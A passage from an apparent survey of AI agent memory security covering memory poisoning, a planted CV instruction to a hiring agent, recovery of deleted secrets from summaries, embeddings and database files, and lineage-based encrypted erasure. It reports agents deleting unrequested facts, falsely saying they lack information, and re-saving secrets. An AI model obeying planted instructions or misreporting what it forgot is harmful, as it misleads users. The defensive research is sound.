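The provider note inherits level 3 from the web page, and the note about the June booking inherits it from the provider note. When the assistant tries to pay the provider, the system can refuse or ask Alice. If a trusted source, such as an invoice from her company, lists a different recipient, the system can correct the recipient and let the payment go ahead.

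The weak point is the estimate of each memory's contribution. Suppose a web page's claim passes through five rewrites, and the estimated contribution starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each later rewrite. The last link would have a weight of about 0.22, so with a threshold of 0.3, the warning would disappear. MemLineage then treats the memory as trusted by default. This default is risky for payments, but an operator can reverse it.

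MemLineage blocked all three kinds of attack in a scripted test without a live model, while signatures alone blocked only one. In six banking tasks with a real model that Ouyang and Hou had deliberately made vulnerable, the attack succeeded every time without MemLineage and never with it. The tests were small and used fixed attacks, so an attacker who adapts to the system might do better. Still, MemLineage could have stopped the £240 payment in Alice's case before anyone knew that the note was false.

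### Emails and payments stay in the world

Restoring the memory store doesn't recover the £240, because the payment is in a bank's records, which the assistant's software can't roll back. If the assistant has also emailed Alice's colleagues telling them to use the "official" provider, deleting its memories won't delete those emails, and a colleague's own assistant may already have saved the claim.

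Su and colleagues exclude such outside effects from ChronoMem's rollback, and Wang and colleagues say their repair can't reverse them either. The assistant can only take a compensating action, a new step that counteracts the old one. It could cancel the ticket, ask the bank for a refund and send her colleagues a correction. Any of these can fail, and the colleagues may read the correction too late.

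Rollback can make matters worse. If the operator restores a version from before the booking, the assistant loses its record of having paid. It might then book the same trip again, or be unable to tell Alice whom to ask for a refund. Rerunning the affected steps carries a similar risk, because it may send an email or make a payment a second time.

The operator should therefore keep a log of external actions outside the memory store, where a rollback can't change it. Before rerunning anything, the software can check this log for steps it must not repeat. Alice can also use the log to see what she still has to put right herself, beginning with a call to her bank.

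## What survives after a memory is deleted?

Deleting a memory usually removes one record, but its information often survives elsewhere. In one test, a single question recovered about two thirds of deleted secrets because a summary still contained them. The assistant can't access other copies, but anyone who obtains the database files can read them.

Suppose Alice deletes the message in which she gave the assistant her door code, 4821. The table lists the places where the code may remain, roughly in order from easiest to hardest to read.

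| Place | Why the code may still be there | How someone could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Other messages, notes and summaries | The deletion removed only one record | Ask the assistant |
| A session that is still running | It read the code before the deletion | Ask in that session |
| Email, files and other tools | They are outside the memory store | Have the assistant search them |
| The database's change history | The software logs the old text | Open the database |
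| Free database pages | The database hasn't reused the space yet | Read the raw files |
| The search index | The index hides the embedding but keeps it | Read the raw files and decode the embedding |
| Backups | Someone made them before the deletion | Restore or copy a backup |
| Model weights | The provider trained a model on the chat | Question that model |

### Copies in other memories

The assistant makes many of the copies. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) added 71 invented secrets, such as door codes, to long conversations and had Qwen2.5-7B write memories from them. The model copied the exact secret into a derived memory in 60 cases. A smaller Qwen model did so for 14 of 35 secrets, so a model that writes more thorough memories may leave more copies to delete.

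The researchers then deleted the original messages and searched what was left. They found the secret, or at least a memory about its topic, in 70 of the 71 cases. Encrypting each record separately and destroying the deleted message's key reduced this only to 67, because the derived memories had their own keys.

Searching for a deleted fact won't find every copy. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells a chatbot that they live in Paris. After the two messages that say so are deleted, a reader can still work out the location from later replies. This happens even when the model receives only the last five messages, because one reply can carry the information forward to the next.

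Ohrimenko also found the problem in commercial products. After she removed a fact from Copilot's saved memories, Copilot replied that it would not retain the fact, but then mentioned it again because the chat history still contained it.

### Does a deleted secret come back?

Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, measured how often a model reveals a secret after its source record is gone. A correct answer alone wouldn't prove that the secret had survived, since the model might have guessed it. They therefore ran each test twice:

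- In the first run, the agent received a message containing an invented code. The software built a summary of the stored messages and then deleted the original message.
- In the second run, a neutral message replaced the one with the code. Everything else was the same.

Both agents then received one direct question asking for the code. Qwen2.5-7B gave the exact code in 136 of 200 cases (68%) in one set, and in 128 of 200 (64%) in another set with new names, wording and kinds of code. The matched agents that had never seen the code did not give it in any case. Deletion also worked when the store held only the original messages and no summary.

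The software built each summary by joining the stored messages word for word, so the code was always included. A model writing the summary might leave the code out, so the 68% doesn't estimate how often a real product would leak. But it does show that getting a leftover code takes no special skill. Saleh and colleagues also tried strategies that could ask up to ten questions, and 3,081 of those strategies' 3,088 successes came on the first question.

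#### A code in separate pieces

A secret can survive even if no record contains all of it. Suppose an assistant has one note that Alice's door code is her flat number followed by her floor number, another that she lives in flat 48, and a third that she lives on floor 21. A search for "4821" would find nothing, but the assistant could still work out the code.

In a separate experiment, Saleh and colleagues stored the three parts of each code in different places and made the rule for joining them public. Three models rebuilt the exact code in 62% to 99% of cases. When one part was missing, the models never recovered the full code, but they usually revealed the other two parts.

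The models sometimes failed to combine the parts. In the main test, each set included 50 codes whose parts came from separate records, and Qwen recovered none of them. Reconstruction seems to depend on how clearly the memory presents the parts and the rule.

#### Deleting the summaries too

Recovery fell to zero when the software also deleted every summary that had drawn on the deleted message and rebuilt those summaries from the remaining messages. This worked because the benchmark built all the summaries itself and recorded every source. Real memory stores often lack these records, and the MemoRepair tests showed that even a few missing links can leave many affected entries in use.

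#### Revealing, saving and recalling

Saleh and colleagues separate three events that can follow a deletion:

1. **Disclosure:** the model reveals the code.
2. **Write-back:** the agent saves the revealed code as a new memory.
3. **Later recall:** a fresh session, with no access to the earlier conversation, reveals the code again.

One tested filter stores a protected fingerprint of the deleted text and rejects any new memory that matches it exactly. The filter stopped every write-back but had no effect on disclosure, which happens earlier. It also couldn't remove the summary that already contained the code.

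In the first set of one experiment, Qwen disclosed 76 codes. In a fresh session, it revealed 64 of them again when the filter blocked write-back, and all 76 when it didn't. So the filter prevented some later leaks, but most came from what was already in the store. With the other two models, write-back made little consistent difference. The filter would miss a code with a small change in format, such as "48-21".

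#### A leak that counted as zero

The first version of the benchmark asked models to put their answer in one field of a structured reply, but the scoring program checked a different field. It therefore scored Mistral and Phi-3 as recovering no codes, although their replies in the first set contained the code in 77 and 78 of 104 cases, respectively.

After the researchers made the two formats match, the official scores rose to 75 and 78. A company that relied on the first version would have concluded that deletion worked perfectly. Tests of deletion should therefore also search the full text of each reply for the secret.

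### Asking an assistant to forget

Alice might tell the assistant to forget her code instead of using a delete button. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 135 such requests in 50 invented dialogues. Some requests concerned a single fact, while others covered a whole period, a category such as medical information, or a conclusion the user had never stated.

Each dialogue has a second version in which small talk replaces the request. If a system doesn't know the fact in that version either, it gets no credit for forgetting it. To pass, a system has to:

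- say that the information is unavailable, or give the new value if the user asked to replace it
- keep the old information secret under five kinds of attack, such as role play and yes-or-no guessing
- still answer questions about unrelated facts
- learn a new fact of the same kind, where the test includes this step.

No system passed more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%), and most passed none. The table shows some of the results.

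| System and model | Forgot when asked directly | Resisted attacks | Kept unrelated facts | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5% | 4.7% | 80.0% | 0% |
| LangMem, GPT-5.6 Luna | 37.9% | 25.6% | 20.0% | 0% |
| LangMem, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 40.6% | 35.7% | 74.0% | 1.5% |
| Full history in the prompt, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.6% | 32.9% | 46.0% | 0.7% |

The pass mark is strict, because one wrong answer about an unrelated fact fails the whole request. But the separate scores are also poor, and even on direct questions the best system forgot only about half of what it should have.

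In most systems, the request to forget never led to a deletion. The simplest system stored the request like any other message, so if Alice wrote "Please forget my door code, 4821", it would save another copy of the code. The test used only requests made in conversation, so its results don't show how well a delete button would work.

With GPT-5.6 Luna, LangMem instead deleted facts that no request had mentioned, including a user's street address. With the full history in the prompt, DeepSeek couldn't delete anything, but it often refused to answer questions about unrelated facts. Of its 81 failures on those questions, 66 were the same blanket statement that it didn't have the information.

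### Why a refusal doesn't prove forgetting

If Alice asks for her door code and the assistant replies that it doesn't know, there are at least three possible explanations. The code may be gone, which is the only one of the three that counts as forgetting. The search may have missed the code, or the model may have it but refuse to output it.

In *MEMCUT*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how much information can remain when a search for a deleted memory finds nothing. They designed 456 secrets, each with a set of ordinary messages that together reveal it. In one example, a user asks the assistant to forget that their company hired a firm owned by the chief financial officer's wife. Other messages, none of which reveals the secret alone, still mention the contract, the firm's owner, the owner's husband and his job.

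The researchers marked every smallest set of messages that is enough to work out each secret. Let D be the messages that state the secret and X the messages that the software deletes. Forgetting succeeds if

D ⊆ X, and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every sufficient set S.

The software has to delete every direct statement of the secret and at least one message from each set that would together reveal it. On average, it needs to delete only three messages from the trail, if they are the right ones.

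To test this, the researchers asked a model multiple-choice questions about each secret, first letting it use the memory system's own search and then giving it all the surviving evidence directly. The table shows the results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with a store that keeps every message word for word.

| What the software deleted | Correct using the system's search | Correct when given the evidence |
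|---|---|---|
| Only the message stating the secret | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| That message and the ten closest search results | 22.6% | 60.1% |
| That message and ten chosen by a model | 10.3% | 44.3% |

After the most careful clean-up, asking an ordinary question revealed about one secret in ten, but more than four in ten could still be recovered from evidence left in the memory store. Across all five memory designs and four models, 85% to 99% of secrets could be recovered from the remaining evidence after the direct statement was deleted, and 39% to 76% could be recovered after the model had chosen ten more messages to delete.

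The clean-up often failed because it looked for messages similar to the request. This can miss a dinner invitation that names the firm's owner and her husband, since it has little in common with a request about a contract. In the example above, the software deleted one message supporting each of two reasoning steps, but each step still had a second supporting message. Letting the model choose from 60 candidates instead of 20 reduced recovery by 12.5 to 23.9 percentage points. Deleting all 20 original candidates reduced it much less.

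These percentages don't measure how many real secrets are recoverable, since the researchers deliberately left clues to every secret. A random door code is also harder to infer than a diagnosis or a business relationship. Alice may not want the assistant to delete every message that could hint at a secret, because those messages may also contain appointments and contacts she needs.

### A session that is still running

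When Alice deletes the memory, the door code remains in any session that has already loaded it. The code may be in the conversation, a summary or a plan. It also affects the key-value cache, which stores earlier computations so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation at each step.

Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, compared several ways to make an agent forget something during a running session. They checked whether the agent revealed a secret during an ordinary task, and whether it did so in response to any of six more probing questions. They also tested whether a withdrawn preference still affected the agent's choices. The user had ruled out one of two similar providers and then asked the agent to forget that preference. The last column shows how often the agent still avoided that provider.

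| Method | Revealed in an ordinary task | Revealed by any of six questions | Avoided the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 86–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete the memory record | 86–100% | Not reported | 100% |
| Tell the agent to forget | 0–72% | 100% | 100% |
| Remove the source but keep summaries and plans | 39–94% | 73–97% | 80% |
| Replay the session without the secret | 0% | 0% | 32% |
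| Restart and rerun everything without the secret | 0% | 0% | 32% |

Deleting the memory record made no difference. Telling the agent to forget seemed to help, but the apparent benefit disappeared when the researchers asked the agent what it had been told to forget.

The last column shows an influence that a search for leaked text can't detect. An agent that had never seen the preference avoided the provider 32% of the time, so that is the rate to expect after real forgetting. With the other methods, the agent still avoided the provider 80% or 100% of the time, although it never mentioned the preference.

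#### Replaying the session

Yao and colleagues define forgetting by comparison with a session that never received the secret. Let Rₜ be the session's state after step t, and oₜ what it receives at that step, such as a message or a tool result. The software computes each state from the one before it:

Rₜ = F(Rₜ₋₁, oₜ).

Suppose a secret first appears at step τ and the session is now at step T. Execution-state unlearning means making the session's state at step T the same as it would have been had the secret never appeared.

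The secret doesn't affect anything before step τ, when the assistant first reads it, so the software can keep everything up to that point. It then removes the secret from the record and recomputes the remaining T − τ + 1 steps. If Alice's assistant reads the door code at step 31 of a 40-step session, the software has to replay ten steps instead of all 40. Yao and colleagues prove that no exact method can always replay fewer steps unless it can tell which parts of the later states the secret affected.

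When only the secret's own entries were cut from the cache, the agent still revealed the secret in up to 93% of cases, because the model had computed the surrounding entries after reading it.

In the main tests, replay required the model to process 133 tokens on average, compared with 1,235 for a full restart. Ordinary caching cut the restart to 202 tokens, so replay saved only 69 more. That saving also depended on knowing which later steps were unrelated to the secret, as half of them were.

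Replay needs a full log of the session and a way to reproduce tool results without repeating real actions. It also doesn't account for later messages that the user would have written differently. For a short chat, Alice could delete the memory and start a new session, as long as the agent didn't save the code elsewhere during the old one.

### Database files and backups

Mem0 keeps a history of changes to each memory. Ameur and colleagues found that in version 2.2.1, the delete operation writes the memory's text into that history, so deleting a memory can create another copy of it.

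In one test, Mem0 was given six messages containing three secrets, then searched for memories about each secret, and every match was deleted. No live memory mentioned the secrets afterwards, but all three were still in the database files. In a run with 60 messages, six secrets remained in the history. A request for erasure has to cover this history, as with the version logs in Managed Agents.

Even a database that keeps no history usually marks a deleted row's space as free and overwrites it only when it needs the room. In the researchers' test store, the raw files still contained all 35 secrets after an ordinary deletion.

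#### Deleted embeddings

Many vector indexes link each embedding to its neighbours to make searches fast. Removing an embedding would break some of those links, so the software often marks it as deleted and leaves it in the file.

Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, deleted 500 of 5,000 records from the vector database ChromaDB. ChromaDB's normal interface no longer returned the deleted records, but they extracted all 500 embeddings from the index file. They then turned embeddings back into text with Vec2Text, a program that guesses a text and repeatedly revises it to bring its embedding closer to the target embedding.

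The program recovered 25.5% of people's names and 46.4% of places from the deleted embeddings of 98 short biographies, but almost nothing from real intensive-care notes. Even when recovery fails, the embeddings stay in the file, so a better program could decode them later. The program recovered just as much from an old backup of the index as from the current file.

A four-digit door code may be easier to attack than ordinary text, because only 10,000 codes are possible. Someone could embed "Alice's door code is 0000", "Alice's door code is 0001" and every other possibility, then look for the closest match. Ameur and colleagues tried a smaller version of this attack, with 100 candidate sentences for each secret. After an ordinary deletion, the closest match was correct for 26 of 35 secrets. Their candidates also contained different names, so it would be harder to tell apart 10,000 sentences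 that differ only in their digits.

These attacks require access to the files, for example through a stolen backup or a dishonest employee. Someone with only search access learns much less. In *Ghost Echoes*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) found that deleting a record measurably changes which other records a search returns. With five searches, they could detect the change with 61.1% accuracy, but detecting it doesn't reveal the code. Some change is unavoidable because another record moves up to fill the gap.

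### Model weights and other tools

Storing Alice's code in memory doesn't change the model's weights. The code can enter the weights only if somebody trains the model on her data, and deleting every memory doesn't undo that training.

Removing information from a model's weights, called machine unlearning, has received more attention than removing it from an agent's memory. Ding and colleagues found that 112 of 435 works deal with recovery or removal, and that nearly all the deletion research among them concerns weights.

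In *Agentic Unlearning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent has to forget a fact in both its weights and its saved memories, because a copy left in one can restore the fact to the other. They call this backflow. The model may produce a deleted fact from its weights, and the agent may then save it as a new memory, or a leftover memory may be used in the next round of training.

Their method cleans the memory first. It blocks the deleted records from searches, then follows the links to summaries and other derived memories. It removes those that depend only on the deleted records and marks or updates those that have other sources. Next, it trains the model to minimise

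L = L_retain + λT² L_forget.

The first term keeps the model accurate on information it should retain. The second makes its answers about the deleted information resemble those of a randomly initialised model. λ sets the weight given to forgetting, and T controls how sharply the model favours its top answers.

One test cleaned both the weights and the memory of an 8-billion-parameter medical model to make it forget 100 exam questions. Accuracy on those questions fell from 89.3% to 73.0%, while accuracy on other questions stayed about the same. The test also measured how well an attack could detect whether a question had been in the training data. The attack's score fell from 0.637 to 0.552, where 0.5 is chance. Cleaning only the weights left the score at 0.583, and cleaning only the memory left it at 0.621.

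The combined method therefore did best, but 73% is hard to interpret because a medical model can answer many exam questions from general knowledge. Nobody can work out a random door code that way, so the test is less informative about personal secrets than about medical facts.

An agent can also use its tools to recover deleted information. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this in its definition of forgetting. It measures how much of the deleted information comes back for each way the agent can answer and each permitted way of questioning it, and uses the worst result. By this standard, an agent that no longer has the door code in its weights or memory still fails if it can find the code in an email to the courier. Alice would also have to delete that email or stop the assistant from reading it.

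### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't mention agent memory, but it covers any information relating to an identifiable person. That includes a summary about Alice as well as her original message. Three of its articles matter most here:

- **Accuracy (Article 5):** personal data must be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The organisation responsible for the data must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay, considering what it uses the data for.
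- **Erasure (Article 17):** people can have their data erased without undue delay on certain grounds, such as when the organisation no longer needs it or they withdraw their consent and there is no other legal basis for keeping it. There are exceptions, including for legal claims.
- **Notice (Article 19):** the organisation must tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data about a correction or erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It must also tell the person who those recipients are if they ask.

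The accuracy rule probably allows the assistant to keep "Alice cycled to work until September" as history, but not to treat cycling as her current commute. It is difficult to say how completely the door code must be erased. Chakraborttii and colleagues argue that hiding an embedding while leaving it on disk may breach Article 17. Article 17 doesn't specify how to treat search indexes or free database pages.

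A court can also require a company to keep data that its users have deleted. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge in *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, a copyright case, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered chats that ordinary ChatGPT users had deleted, which OpenAI normally removes within 30 days. OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep the logs it had already saved under the order.

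## What would it take to guarantee removal?

Software can guarantee that a deleted memory and everything derived from it become unreadable, even to someone who later steals the files and the current keys. The software must record all of the model's input each time the model writes a memory, encrypt the store from the start and destroy old keys. The guarantee doesn't cover model weights or copies that left the store earlier, and the agent can also lose many memories unrelated to the deleted one.

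### The terms of a guarantee

"We have deleted your door code" could mean several things. A useful guarantee has to answer four questions:

- **Which record?** Alice may mean one message or every mention of the code.
- **Which derived memories?** The promise may stop at her message or extend to its whole lineage closure, including every summary, fact and embedding that the system wrote from it.
- **Against whom?** It is much easier to stop someone who can only question the assistant than someone who has the database files, last night's backup and the encryption keys.
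- **From what moment?** No method can take back what an attacker read before Alice asked for the deletion.

Choosing which record to remove is difficult because people make requests in ordinary language. Xie and colleagues left this choice to the memory systems they tested. One of them, A-MEM, can overwrite a note but can't delete it. It did well when users asked it to replace a fact, but it kept most of the facts they wanted deleted. Ohrimenko suggests showing the user the matching messages, and everything that depends on them, before deleting anything. The guarantees below apply only once someone has picked the right record.

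*Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) defines deletion by comparing two worlds. In one, a user gives a company some data and later asks for its deletion. In the other, the user never provides it. Deletion succeeds if the company's stored data and its communications with others look the same, or nearly the same, in both worlds. The company therefore has to remove whatever it derived from the data, which requires keeping track of how it uses each person's data. It also can't pass the data on, because it couldn't be sure of getting it back.

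The definition helps an honest company check its own deletion process, but it can't detect dishonesty. Garg and colleagues point out that a company generally can't prove to a user that it has deleted something, because it could have made a secret copy.

Ameur and colleagues describe ForgetAgent (Singhal, 2026), which deletes a memory from each layer of an agent's store and issues a receipt. An auditor could use the receipt to check what the software did, but not to rule out other copies. Similarly, Ding and colleagues cite research in which a provider passed a check on machine unlearning while secretly keeping the data.

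### Five ways to remove a memory

The table compares the main methods on these terms.

| Method | What it removes | Who it protects against | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | One record | Someone searching for that record | No other copy exists |
| Deletion along recorded lineage | The record and its recorded descendants | Someone questioning the agent | The record of links is complete |
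| Replay without the input | Its effects on a running session | Someone questioning that session | The session's inputs can be reproduced |
| One key per record | One record, including its encrypted backups | Someone who later steals the files and current keys | No old key or derived copy survives |
| Keys that follow lineage | The record and its descendants, including encrypted backups | Someone who later steals the files and current keys | No old key survives and the links are complete |

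#### Following the links

When software follows the links, reaching every derived copy matters more than how it handles each one. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) compares rewriting a summary from cleaned records, deleting the summary, and replacing it with a redaction marker. All three methods removed the deleted information completely.

Ohrimenko built a chatbot system called DeLLM on this principle. For each new message, it retrieves up to five similar earlier messages, shows the model only those, and records a link from each one to the reply. To delete a message, DeLLM follows the links and removes every reply that depended on it.

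In a test with invented personal facts, GPT-4.1 nano answered 100% of questions about a fact correctly before DeLLM deleted it and 2.5% afterwards. When the model had ordinary memory and was asked to remove the fact, it still answered 96% correctly. Ohrimenko also tried deleting every message similar to the request. To remove as much as DeLLM did, this method had to delete so many messages that accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 100% to 25.8%.

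DeLLM works well because it controls what the model sees. Many chatbots always include the previous exchange in the prompt. Each reply then depends on the one before it, so deleting an early message would require deleting the rest of the conversation.

#### Replaying the session

Yao and colleagues prove that replay can produce exactly the state of a session that never received the secret. The proof assumes that the model's random choices are the same in both runs, that the software can reproduce the session's other inputs, and that the agent has made no lasting changes to the outside world since reading the secret.

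In 450 comparisons using the same random choices, the replayed session gave the same output as a clean one, token for token. Cutting the secret's text from the transcript and rebuilding the session produced a match only 1% of the time. Replay therefore gives a strong guarantee about the session's behaviour, but it leaves old database files and backups untouched.

#### Destroying a key

Software can encrypt those files, using a key (a long random number) to turn the text into what looks like noise. If the software then destroys the key, every encrypted copy becomes unreadable, including backups that nobody can find or rewrite.

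Holepunch (2024), a file-deletion system, gives each file its own key. Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting deleted embeddings with keys that each cover a period of time, called an epoch. In their *Ghost Vectors* experiments, encrypting 500 deleted embeddings and discarding the key took 2.5 milliseconds, and their text-recovery program then recovered nothing.

But the key must be gone too. They warn that deleting it from an ordinary database can leave it in a free page, where an attacker could find it. Backups are also protected only if their embeddings were encrypted before the backup was made. The experiment encrypted the embeddings after deletion, so it doesn't test whether backups are protected.

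The system also produces a signed record of each deletion in about 3 milliseconds. Like any other receipt, this record is evidence only that the operator reported the deletion.

Neither design covers memories that the assistant derived from the deleted record, since those have keys of their own.

### What counts as a parent?

Following lineage works only if the software recorded which records went into each memory, and the MemoRepair tests showed how much damage a few missing links can do. A developer who records the links has to choose between two rules:

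- The **sound rule** lists as parents everything in the model's context when it wrote the memory.
- The **attributed rule** lists only the items that seem to have influenced the memory.

Suppose the assistant reads 40 messages, including the one with Alice's door code, and writes, "Alice is expecting a courier and planning a trip to Leeds." Under the sound rule, all 40 messages are parents of this summary, so forgetting the code also erases it, even though it is harmless. The attributed rule might list only the messages about the delivery and Leeds as parents, so the summary would be kept.

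The attributed rule can miss a parent, though. Ameur and colleagues tested a simple version that chose the three items whose embeddings were closest to the new memory. After forgetting 35 secrets, this version had erased 56 objects, while the sound rule had erased 526. Neither rule left any exact secret readable, but under the attributed rule an attacker could still learn the topic of three secrets. For example, the attacker might learn that someone had a new door code without learning the code.

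*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a better way to measure influence. It slightly changes the model's internal representation of one part of the prompt and measures how much the output probabilities shift. In one example, a job applicant's CV instructs a hiring agent to recommend the applicant regardless of the criteria. That instruction had an estimated influence of 82 bits on the recommendation, compared with 27 for the employer's instructions.

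A machine-checked proof shows that the method's score doesn't understate influence under certain conditions, but the proof covers only small changes to the actual prompt. Replacing "4821" with another code may not be a small change, so a low score doesn't prove that the code had no effect. The method is better suited to detecting attacks than to guaranteeing erasure.

For now, the sound rule is the only safe choice. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes tracking information through a language model as an open problem and concludes that an output must inherit the labels of all its inputs.

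Software can shorten the list of parents, though. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes research in which software identifies the messages that influenced an answer and has the model write the answer again from only those messages. The shorter list is accurate because the model had no other input the second time. The choice of messages could still reveal a little about the ones left out.

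### Why the sound rule works

Ameur and colleagues prove that the sound rule confines a source's influence to its lineage closure. They treat each derived memory d as the output of a function,

d = W(context, θ, ω),

where θ is the model's weights and ω is the randomness it uses while writing. Let s be a source, such as Alice's message, and Cl(s) its lineage closure. If the sources are independent of one another and the software follows the sound rule, the content of everything outside Cl(s) is independent of the content of s.

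The proof considers the memories in the order in which the system created them:

1. By assumption, the other sources don't depend on s.
2. Take a derived memory d outside Cl(s). None of its parents can be in Cl(s), because d would then be in it too.
3. The parents came earlier, so the argument has already shown that their content doesn't depend on s.
4. The parents are everything the model saw when it wrote d, so d doesn't depend on s either.

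If Alice's code had been 7310 instead of 4821, every memory outside the closure would therefore read the same. The lemma has three limits that no storage system can remove:

- **Model weights.** The model may already know the information from its training.
- **The same information in other sources.** If Alice gave her code in two messages, forgetting one leaves the other. *Stashbird* (2026), a memory system, deliberately keeps a fact when another conversation still supports it. That makes sense for a hotel's address but not for a secret.
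- **Copies made earlier.** Deletion can't reach an email that the assistant has already sent to the courier. Mem0 warns developers that deleting from its memory service doesn't clear conversation logs, analytics, uploaded files or training data.

The assumption that sources are independent is also easy to break. Ohrimenko's example is a user who says "I live in Paris" and later mentions running beside the Seine. The user wrote both messages, so the software records no link between them.

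Tool results create a similar gap in agents. Ameur and colleagues treat a tool result as a source, which has no parents. Suppose the assistant sends Alice's code to a courier company, and the company's system replies, "The driver will use 4821." That reply would remain after Alice deletes her original message. Developers could close this gap by also linking each tool result to everything in the model's context when it called the tool.

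### How Linera makes a whole closure unreadable

Ameur and colleagues designed Linera, which combines the sound rule with encryption. It encrypts each memory under its own key and calculates the keys so that removing one memory's key also removes the keys of all its descendants.

**Generating the keys.** Linera gives each memory a random label, called a tag (t). A function F combines a master secret S with the tag to produce a value F(S, t). For a source such as Alice's message, this value is the encryption key, so the software can recalculate the key whenever it needs to read the message.

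**Puncturing the master secret.** F is a puncturable function, which means the software can replace S with a new secret that produces every value except a chosen one. *SafetyPin* (2020), a design for encrypted backups, uses a related method to make a key that can decrypt everything the old key could except one item.

Linera does this with a tree of secrets. Starting from the top, each secret produces two more, down to one value per tag. Nobody can work out a secret from the ones below it.

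Suppose the tags have three binary digits, which allows eight values from 000 to 111. To puncture tag 101, the software discards the top secret and keeps three lower ones:

- the secret for tags that begin with 0, which produces four values
- the secret for tags that begin with 11, which produces two
- the value for tag 100.

Together they produce seven of the eight values, but nothing left can produce the value for 101. Linera's real tags have 32 digits, so each puncture adds at most 32 small secrets to the stored state.

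**Linking a child's key to its parents.** Suppose the assistant writes a summary r from Alice's door-code message s₁ and her message about the courier s₂. It later writes a profile note n from the summary. Linera calculates their keys as

k(r) = H(k(s₁), k(s₂), F(S, t(r)))

k(n) = H(k(r), F(S, t(n))),

where H is a mixing function whose output nobody can predict without knowing all the inputs.

When Alice asks the assistant to forget s₁, the software punctures S at that message's tag. The software can no longer calculate k(s₁), so it can't calculate k(r) or k(n) either. The message, the summary and the profile note become unreadable in one step, wherever their encrypted copies are stored. The courier message stays readable because its key doesn't depend on s₁.

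Each derived memory also has its own value in the formula, so the software can puncture a summary and its descendants without losing the messages the summary was made from.

Embeddings need the same protection. Linera encrypts them in blocks, and each block's key depends on the keys of all the memories in it. When the user deletes one of those memories, the software rebuilds the block without it, and old copies of the block become unreadable.

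Linera can make the descendants unreadable without finding them, but only if it recorded their parents correctly when the model wrote them. If another tool gives the model a memory and Linera doesn't record that, the key of a new memory derived from it won't depend on the memory the tool supplied.

### What "secure" means here

Ameur and colleagues call their guarantee lineage-complete forward-secure erasure. "Forward-secure" means that someone who steals the current secret can't use it to read what the software has already erased. They define the guarantee as a game against an attacker:

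1. The attacker chooses what goes into the store and which memories derive from which. They also see every encrypted file the system ever writes, including old versions and backups.
2. The attacker submits two texts of equal length. The system stores one of them, chosen at random.
3. The attacker has the system forget that memory or one of its ancestors.
4. The attacker receives the current master secret and guesses which text the system stored.

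The attacker's advantage is |2 × P(correct guess) − 1|. It is 0 for an attacker who tosses a coin, 0.5 for one who is right 75% of the time, and 1 for one who is always right. A store meets the definition if no attacker with realistic computing power can get an advantage noticeably above 0.

The proof that Linera meets it shows that the attacker can't predict any descendant's key. After the puncture, the value for the forgotten tag is a random number that the attacker never received, and every descendant's key depends on that number, directly or through another key. The attacker therefore learns nothing useful from text encrypted under those keys. Even with about 2⁶⁴ attempts at guessing hidden values, the attacker's advantage from guessing would be less than 2⁻¹⁵⁵.

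The definition leaves out several risks:

- An attacker who obtains the master secret before the puncture can read everything it unlocks.
- The text may be in the computer's working memory at the moment of deletion.
- The attacker can see the size of each memory, when the system created it and how many descendants it had.

In practice, old copies of the master secret may be the biggest risk. If last night's backup contains yesterday's secret, anyone who steals the backup can read Alice's code. Backups should therefore include the encrypted memories but not the secret that unlocks them. Ameur and colleagues suggest keeping the secret in a hardware security module, a device built to protect keys.

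They also argue that an operator can show that no key to the forgotten memory exists anywhere. That claim is too strong if someone could have copied the master secret earlier. Special hardware makes copying harder, but a user still has to trust that the operator set it up correctly and kept no unencrypted text elsewhere.

### The test with 71 secrets

Ameur and colleagues planted their 71 secrets in ten long conversations from the LoCoMo benchmark, with 5,953 messages in 272 sessions. In one version of the test, the model that wrote the memories summarised whole sessions and also read earlier memories. In the other, it extracted facts from four messages at a time.

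After asking each system to forget the messages containing the secrets, they gave the attacker every file and all the current keys. They counted a secret as leaked if the attacker could do any of the following:

- read it in a surviving memory
- find it in the raw bytes of the files
- pick out its embedding from 100 candidates
- read a derived memory that mentioned its topic.

| Method | Leaked with session summaries | Leaked with four-message windows |
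|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 | 70 |
| One key per record, or per period | 67 | 69 |
| Linera with the attributed rule | 13 | 0 |
| Linera with the sound rule | 0 | 0 |

The count includes partial leaks. With one key per record and session summaries, the attacker could read the exact secret in 60 cases. Most of the others probably revealed only the topic.

The comparison also doesn't rule out separate keys, because the researchers had those systems erase only the original message, as designed. Destroying the keys of all its descendants should protect the secrets too, if the software finds every one. Linera's advantage is that a single puncture covers them all.

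Linera's zero leakage follows from its design, so the test mainly checks that the program works and measures how much the alternatives leak. A more capable model might copy secrets more or less often, which would change the alternatives' results but not Linera's guarantee.

The researchers also added Linera to Mem0 with about 140 lines of code. In a run with 60 messages, the attacker found no forgotten secrets, but only 3 of the 130 memories survived. Mem0 gives its model the last ten messages when it extracts facts. As a result, many harmless memories had a forgotten message among their parents.

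### What it costs in other memories

The loss depends mainly on how many source messages are behind each memory. Suppose a user forgets a random share p of all messages, and a memory derives from f of them. Each of those messages survives with probability 1 − p, and the memory survives only if all of them do. Its chance of survival is therefore about

(1 − p)^f.

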